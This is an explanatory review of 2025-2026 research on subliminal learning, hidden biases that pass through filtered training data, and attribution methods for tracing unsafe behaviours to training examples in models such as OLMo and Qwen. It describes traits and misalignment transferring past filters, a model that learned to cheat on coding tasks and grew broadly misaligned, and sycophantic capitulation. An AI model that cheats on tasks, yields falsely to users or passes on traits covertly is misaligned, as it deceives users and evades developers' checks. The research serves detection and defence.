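In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model picks up a trait from data that has no visible relation to that trait. In the standard experiment, researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers. They then train a student model on the remaining lists, without the instruction, and ask it about its favourite animal.

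*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports that the original Qwen2.5-7B chose cats in 3.1 per cent of its answers, and a student of an unbiased teacher did so in 2.9 per cent. When the teacher was biased towards cats, the student chose them in 91.1 per cent. Cloud's team found that misalignment can pass from teacher to student in the same way.

The team found no transfer between models that started from different initial parameters, and its mathematical analysis offered a possible explanation. Suppose one parameter, θ, controls both a model's number output, 2θ, and its preference for cats, θ. Training the teacher to prefer cats raises θ from 1 to 1.5, so its number output rises from 2 to 3. A student that starts at θ = 1 and learns to output 3 must raise θ to 1.5, which also raises its preference for cats. If separate parameters controlled numbers and cats, the student could learn to output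 3 without changing its preference for cats.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since shown in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that transfer can happen without a shared start, though a shared start makes it much stronger. They mainly used Pythia, a family of small open models. In the table, a run counts as a transfer if the student favoured the target animal more than any student of an unbiased teacher did.

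| Teacher and student | Runs with transfer | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial parameters, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Part of the signal was in how often each number appeared. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. After this change, 40 to 92 per cent of the effect remained in Pythia models and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models. A filter that checks one list at a time cannot detect these frequencies, because they are a property of the whole dataset.

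The effect can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested a student model whose teacher favoured wolves. The student named wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training. After training, it named them in 50.4 per cent when it had the same standing instructions as during training, but in only 12.9 per cent without them. The effect vanished when they trained all of the model's parameters instead of a small add-on, although Tang and colleagues did get transfer in Pythia when training all parameters.

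Some training methods use no text written by the teacher model, so a filter has none to inspect. Askin and colleagues tested one such method, in which the student model wrote its own answers to harmless prompts and a misaligned teacher only scored the words. The student still became misaligned, and more so than when it imitated the teacher's answers. A developer who uses this method has to check the teacher as well as the data.

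### When removing suspect examples fails

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in ordinary language. They built datasets of short answers to everyday requests, written by a teacher model with a hidden liking for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. They removed the answers that visibly referred to the favoured subject, but models trained on the rest still acquired the liking, even when they and the teacher were made by different companies. Models trained on answers from an unbiased teacher almost never named these subjects as favourites.

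The researchers then tested 11 defences. In the strongest filtering test, a language model was given a full description of the manipulation, including the favoured subject, and removed suspect examples. The main filters caught at most 5.8 per cent of the biased examples, similar to the share they flagged in clean data. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the favoured subject after training on the remaining examples.

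| Favoured subject | Random 10% removed | Suspect examples removed | Every answer reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

These filters can work in other cases, since language models with similar information caught every manipulated example in four other test datasets. The researchers suggest that the bias here lies in subtle patterns of wording and framing that models already associate with the subject. If nearly every example carries a little of the bias, removing the few most suspicious ones leaves most of it in place.

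Questioning the model after training worked better than filtering. When the researchers asked models that favoured Reagan about their favourite things, another model flagged a problem in every test, but it also falsely flagged a clean model in 30 per cent of tests. The experiments mostly concern preferences, so they do not show that dangerous behaviour would be equally hard to filter out. The researchers also did not formally test whether people could spot the biased examples.

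In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported a case closer to real training. A model that learned to cheat on coding tasks from the company's production training also began to misbehave in other ways. Askin and colleagues note that filtering out the cheating episodes did not remove the wider misalignment. The case was still partly staged, because the researchers had first given the model information about ways to cheat.

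### Predicting the effect before training

If filters miss these effects, developers could try to estimate what a whole dataset would do to a model. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, do this without training. They run the examples through the original model, record its activations at the last token of each, and take the average, h. While the model answers test questions, they add this average to its activations, a:

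a′ = a + αh.

The number α sets the strength of the change. If the model now names pandas more often as its favourite animal, the method predicts that training on the data would have a similar effect. The table gives results for Qwen3-14B on four deliberately biased datasets that look harmless.

| Favoured subject | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
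| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

A keyword filter and GPT-4o, which judged the data by its meaning, found no risk in any of the four datasets. The new method's estimates were close for pandas and the United Kingdom, far too low for Reagan, and in the wrong direction for New York. Training on ordinary data also nearly eliminated the model's preference for New York, so the hidden bias probably did not cause that drop.

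These results probably overstate how well the method works, because Wang and colleagues tried a range of values for α and reported the best result. A developer who did not yet know the outcome could not be sure which value to use. The datasets also contained only biased examples, while real ones would mix them with ordinary data. The method's main advantage is that it takes about a fifth of the computing time of training.

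The method's predictions of unsafe behaviour were less useful. The original model gave unsafe answers in 40.8 per cent of tests. Training it on any one of four datasets (two of ordinary instructions, one of secure code and one of insecure code) raised this to between 41.9 and 47.9 per cent. The method predicted the largest increases for the two instruction sets, which caused the smallest. Secure code also raised the rate more than insecure code did, so the test provides little evidence about whether the method can predict emergent misalignment.

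*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) presents a method that tries to put a dataset's hidden trait into words. It searches for the standing instruction that would make the original model most likely to produce the data. On number lists generated by teacher models with a favourite animal, the method identified the animal in 18 of 20 runs, while seven standard search methods never did.

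The method also worked on examples taken from real data about which answers people or models prefer. The researchers had selected examples that would make a model sycophantic or misaligned. Because the method fits one instruction to the whole dataset, it can use signals too weak to see in any single example. It may be less suited to accidental patterns like those in Tülu 3, which no single instruction produced.

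Li and colleagues predicted which questions would elicit misconduct from a model after fine-tuning on data already known to cause it. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 questions lay from the average training example in the model's activations. After fine-tuning, models tended to give worse answers to the closer questions. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and misconduct averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that misconduct always decreased with distance. A developer could use these distances to decide which questions to test first.

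## Can the training examples behind an unsafe behaviour be found and removed?

A developer who notices a model misbehaving can try to trace the behaviour to the training examples that caused it. This is called training data attribution. If it succeeds, the developer can remove those examples and retrain the model without losing what it learned from the rest of the data.

The most direct method is to remove one example at a time, retraining each time to see whether the behaviour changes. For a dataset of 378,000 examples, that would take 378,000 training runs, so researchers instead score every example by how much it is estimated to contribute to the behaviour, remove the highest-scoring ones together, and retrain once. They can check whether the scores were useful by removing the same number of examples at random, retraining, and comparing the results.

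### Four ways to rank examples

One option is to have a language model judge each training example by scoring it against a description of the behaviour. The judge needs no access to the trained model's internal workings, but it can only recognise what is visible in the text.

Gradient-based methods estimate what would happen to the behaviour if an example counted slightly more in training. Let φ measure how strongly the model shows the behaviour, and let L(z) be its training error on example z. The influence of z is

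I(z) = −∇φ · H⁻¹∇L(z).

The gradient ∇φ lists how much the behaviour changes when each of the model's parameters increases a little, and ∇L(z) does the same for the error. The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters to lower the error. The Hessian, H, corrects for how the gradients change as the parameters move.

Suppose a model has two parameters and H has no effect. If ∇φ is (2, −1), the behaviour grows when the first parameter rises or the second falls. An example with an error gradient of (−3, 1) has an influence of −[2 × (−3) + (−1) × 1] = 7, so it promotes the behaviour. An example with an error gradient of (1, 2) has an influence of 0. For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have about 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

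A probe is cheaper. The developer trains it to recognise the behaviour and then runs it on every training example.

The fourth method compares the change in activations seen in the model's answers with the change in activations that each training example encourages. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) applies it to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Goodfire is a company that builds tools for inspecting models' internal workings.

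The method starts with prompts that the model answers differently after preference training. For each prompt, Goodfire ran both the old and the new answer through the model from before that training, and averaged the activations over each answer. They then subtracted the old answer's average from the new one's to get a vector, or list of numbers, that describes the change. The average of these vectors over 150 prompts is the behaviour vector, b.

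Each training pair gets a vector of its own, d, which is the average for the accepted answer minus the average for the rejected one. The pair's score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

cos(b, d) = (b · d) ÷ (|b| × |d|).

Here b · d is the sum of the products of matching numbers in b and d, and |b| is the length of b, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If b is (3, 4) and d is (8, 6), the score is (24 + 24) ÷ (5 × 10) = 0.96, so the pair pushes the model almost exactly towards the new behaviour. A pair with d = (4, −3) scores 0 and is unrelated to that behaviour, while one with d = (−3, −4) scores −1 and pushes the model in the opposite direction. Dividing by the lengths keeps a pair from ranking highly just because its two answers are very different.

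### When removal worked

Goodfire tested this on OLMo 2 7B, an open model from Ai2. After preference training, the model complied with some harmful requests that it had refused before, a fault nobody had planted. For the preference data, Ai2 collected answers from a pool of 20 language models and used GPT-4o to grade them. Ai2 then took the best answer to each prompt as the accepted one and a random other answer as the rejected one.

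Most of the highest-ranked pairs had a harmful or explicit request, an accepted answer that complied and a rejected answer that refused. The lowest-ranked pairs were often about the same subjects, but their accepted answers refused. A topic-based filter would have removed both kinds, including the pairs that taught the model to refuse.

Goodfire changed the data in three ways and repeated the preference training each time.

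| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with an answer from any of four source models | 84% |

Removing 30,000 pairs did not noticeably worsen the model's ability to do mathematics or follow instructions, though over-refusal rose slightly. Swapping the answers made the model a little worse at mathematics.

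The 84 per cent result is less impressive than it looks because removing four of the 20 source models would discard about 37 per cent of the pairs if the models contributed equally, compared with 8 per cent for the first method. Goodfire also tried four ways of choosing the source models, and each picked a different set of four. The best set came from a variant that compared each pair with all 150 prompts separately.

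Goodfire also ranked the same data with a judge and with a gradient-based method. Both did better than the activation method when Goodfire removed a small number of pairs, but worse when it removed 30,000. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the activation method, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge. The $30 doesn't include the cost of building the behaviour vector, which required generating and grading more than three million answers.

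### Looking for a behaviour instead of similar words

Gradient-based methods usually start from a single answer that shows the behaviour, and they can find training examples that only share its vocabulary. In an example from *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), a model answered a question about revenge with violent advice, and also mentioned identity checks and free speech law. The standard method traced this answer to training texts about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants.

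Their alternative replaces the answer with a concept, such as the trait "evil", represented by a vector v. They measure how training on an example would change the model's activations in the direction of v. In the formula above, φ becomes v · a, where a is the model's activations on a test prompt. For the revenge question, the highest-ranked subjects became slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

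Kowal and colleagues also showed mathematically that probes are a simplified version of this method. Without H and the way each parameter affects the activations, the method compares v with the change that training on the example pushes towards, which is roughly the difference between the activations for the example's answer and those for the answer the model would have given anyway. If the model's own answer is left out too, the score is v multiplied by the example's activations, which is what a linear probe computes. For 1,000 examples, the full method took 1,170 seconds and the probe took 57.

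The researchers tested the methods on mixtures of harmless examples and bad examples known to cause emergent misalignment. Concept Influence separated the two kinds better than standard influence on all four datasets. The probe was competitive when the bad examples resembled the behaviour, as with bad medical advice, but sometimes failed completely when they were mathematical mistakes. Kowal and colleagues therefore recommend gradient-based methods when the training data and the behaviour are far apart, and probes when they are close.

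They also tried real human-written conversations, of which 2 to 3 per cent were toxic. Training on all of them raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5 per cent that the probe ranked safest gave the same instruction score and an "evil" score of 0.8. Some of the difference in "evil" scores may come from training on less data.

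Attribution is harder when the data also contains safe examples that look like the unsafe ones. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, hides fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. A second version adds harmful prompts paired with safe answers, such as refusals. Developers often include such examples to make a model safer. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score less than 0.01.

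| Method | Ordinary conversations only | Safe look-alikes added |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of activations, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| Similarity of gradients, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |

The attribution methods confused refusals with the harmful answers they resembled, while the guard models' performance hardly changed. WildGuard had some advantage, since one of the three sources of unsafe examples came from its own project. Guard models also detect only harm that is visible in the text, so they would be little help in finding the training examples behind, say, sycophancy.

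Goodfire did not have the same trouble with refusals, possibly because its examples paired an accepted answer with a rejected one. Subtracting the rejected answer from the accepted one cancels much of their shared subject and style, leaving the difference between complying and refusing. This isn't possible with the examples in *DATE-LM*, which have only one answer each.

### When removal did no better than chance

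In July 2026, Rosser and Lee published a much less encouraging result for OLMo 3, the next generation of the same family. They chose seven behaviours that appeared to grow during supervised fine-tuning: using bold type, presenting both sides of a question, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They ranked the training examples with all four kinds of method, removed the top 10 or 25 per cent, and retrained the model.

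For six of the seven behaviours, this was generally no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2 per cent of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the top 10 per cent didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often. A probe seemed to work for ethical frameworks, but that retrained model had barely learned to act as an assistant, and it scored low on every other behaviour too.

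Refusal was the exception, because removing the examples that the judge or the probe ranked highest made the model refuse less. Rosser and Lee also trained a model on coding problems alone, and it refused no more often than before fine-tuning. When they added the top-ranked refusal examples, refusals returned. The other six behaviours all appeared after training on coding problems alone, although bold type and validating feelings were less common than usual.

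The ranking methods were not obviously at fault. Rosser and Lee built a test set from 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, and 6,000 harmless conversations. They used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

| Method | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| Gradient-based influence | 70.8% | 12.15% |
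| Change in activations | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |

The gradient-based method found slightly more of the bad examples than the activation method, but removing the examples it found reduced misalignment far less. Some bad examples must therefore do more damage than others, so counting how many a method finds is a poor substitute for retraining without them. A judge could easily identify the bad examples in this test set, because risky financial advice looks very different from ordinary conversation.

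Rosser and Lee suggest two reasons why removal failed on the real data. Fine-tuning may teach the behaviours through faint signals spread over all the examples. Or the model may have already learned them from assistants in its earlier training data, and fine-tuning may only make it act more consistently like those assistants.

The researchers lean towards the second explanation for OLMo 3, because its earlier training already included a lot of reasoning and assistant-style text. Starting the earlier model's reasoning with "Okay," was enough to move most of the behaviours towards the levels seen after fine-tuning, but it did not increase refusals. When the researchers started from a version that had not been trained on the assistant-style text, removal worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings.

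To save money, the researchers used 25,000 examples, about 1 per cent of the full set, and trained a small add-on instead of the whole model. The resulting model gave a usable assistant-style answer only 49 per cent of the time, compared with 14.5 per cent before fine-tuning and 98 per cent for the version of OLMo 3 that Ai2 released. Some behaviours may therefore have appeared to grow partly because the model had started to answer the question.

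One reader questioned Rosser and Lee's finding that deleting bold type from training examples did not reduce it in the model's answers. In a quick attempt to repeat the experiment, the reader found that deleting it from the right examples did reduce it, but warned that the attempt could contain mistakes. The reader's model also used bold in 69 per cent of its answers before any fine-tuning, against 29 per cent in the original experiment. The researchers accepted that their findings do not apply to pretraining, where filters can remove knowledge of a whole subject.

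Another reader thought both explanations could be true. On this view, the data makes the model more like a particular character who happens to like bold type or hold liberal opinions, and the signs of that character are scattered through the text in ways nobody can spot by reading it.

### Few examples or many?

The two OLMo results suggest that removal works when a few examples cause the behaviour, and fails when the cause is spread over the whole dataset. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of the second claim. It applies Goodfire's method to a different behaviour in OLMo 3's preference training.

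Their test uses 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly. The user then disputes each answer, with replies ranging from "Are you sure?" to a demand for a correction, and the researchers count how often the model switches to a wrong answer. The model switched 12 per cent of the time before preference training and 32 per cent afterwards.

The training data contained no visible cause. Only 11 of about 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and the model didn't give up a right answer to please the user in any of them. Accepted answers agreed with the user's opinion slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9 per cent against 6.4 per cent).

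Removing the 60,000 highest-ranked pairs did not reduce the sycophancy. Blank and colleagues departed slightly from Goodfire's procedure by running the new answers through the retrained model instead of the original one, but a second ranking method did no better. Training on the 25,000 pairs that this method rated most sycophantic made a model at most 3 percentage points more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random pairs.

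The cause was the choice of source models. In about half the pairs, a large Qwen model had written every accepted answer and a very small one every rejected answer. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to the user. The rate was 35 per cent when the researchers trained only on these pairs, and 0.6 per cent when they swapped all the labels so that the small model's answers became the accepted ones.

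They then repeated the training with 15 combinations of source models. In each, one model wrote the accepted answers and another wrote the rejected ones. The natural logarithm of the ratio of the first model's sycophancy rate to the second's accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy. The trait passed between model families, which is unusual in subliminal learning.

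A random 75,000 of the Qwen pairs, less than 30 per cent of the dataset, were enough to produce the full effect. A developer could therefore discard most of the data at random without making the model less sycophantic. This is strong evidence that the cause of a behaviour can be spread across too many examples for removal to work, at least for sycophancy in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The other half of the rule needs changing, because the harmful examples don't have to be few. They made up half of Rosser and Lee's test set, and the judge still removed nearly all of them because it could distinguish them from the rest. In OLMo 2, a ranking could separate the harmful pairs because the accepted answer complied and the rejected one refused. No ranking could isolate the pairs behind the sycophancy in OLMo 3, because training on almost any pairs would produce it.

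Before ranking the training examples, a developer can check whether removing some of them is likely to work by training a model on an unrelated part of the data. If that model still shows the behaviour, as OLMo 3 did when trained on coding problems, removing selected examples will probably fail, and changing how the data is produced would make more sense. Blank and colleagues recommend using source models that are about equally sycophantic, which in practice could mean having a judge choose answers from a large pool. Swapping every label would also work, but it would train the model to imitate the weaker model's answers.

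### Inspecting preference data before training

Attribution normally begins after a model has misbehaved. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) try to predict, before any training, what a model will learn from preference data. They studied Dolci, the same collection of about 260,000 pairs that Blank and colleagues used.

The researchers ran the accepted and rejected answers through the model and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into recognisable features. They grouped features that tend to occur together into concepts, such as refusal or religious discussion, and compared how often each concept appeared in accepted and rejected answers. If 10 per cent of pairs show signs of refusal only in the accepted answer and 15 per cent only in the rejected answer, the balance is −5 percentage points, and the model should learn to refuse less. They also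 compared similar pairs with the rest of the data, to allow for general differences such as accepted answers being longer.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a shorter account of the work, reports an R² of 0.9 for these predictions, meaning that they account for 90 per cent of the variation in how much the concepts changed as the model learned. The figure applies to concepts that appear across the whole dataset. For changes limited to particular kinds of prompt, many of which made up only about 0.1 per cent of the data, R² was 0.58. The researchers measured the changes on prompts from Dolci, so R² might be lower on new prompts.

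The method found real problems. It predicted that training on Dolci would weaken the model's refusals, and the trained model did comply with more harmful requests. It also found pairs that taught the model to praise nonsensical physics theories, invent web links on sensitive subjects, and recognise test questions. Other pairs taught it to write stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a behaviour few developers would think to test for.

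A method with a high R² can still miss some unsafe changes. Bhalla and colleagues found little clear sycophancy in Dolci outside the physics examples, and scores on their general sycophancy tests changed only slightly after training. But Blank and colleagues found that training on the same data more than doubled how often a model gave in to a user who disputed a correct answer. Both results can be right because the tests measured different things, but a developer who relied on the inspection of Dolci could easily have missed the problem.

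Bhalla and colleagues also compared ways of preventing a model from learning an unwanted concept. Besides removing examples, they tried changing the reward directly:

r′ = r − λs,

where r is the original reward for an answer, s measures how strongly the answer shows the concept, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With the sign reversed, the same formula encourages a concept. Used to encourage refusals of harmful requests, it was the only method that worked fairly consistently on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters without making them refuse more harmless requests. Removing examples can only stop a model from learning something, while a larger λ can push it further than the data would.

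Narrow behaviours were harder to prevent. The researchers tried to stop the model from learning four of them, and only the invented links fell by a statistically significant amount, though not to their level before preference training. Preference training still made the model more willing to write the strange stories after the researchers used a text search to remove the matching pairs, which had looked like the cause. They then found a much larger group of similar stories in the supervised fine-tuning data, where the model had probably learned the behaviour. Other preference pairs may have strengthened it.

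Removing even a small, recognisable group of examples can therefore fail to remove the behaviour if the model learned it at an earlier stage. Google DeepMind has found that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The company cautions that this may not hold for other models or future versions of Gemini. Where it does hold, a developer who searches only the data from the last stage of training is likely to miss the cause.
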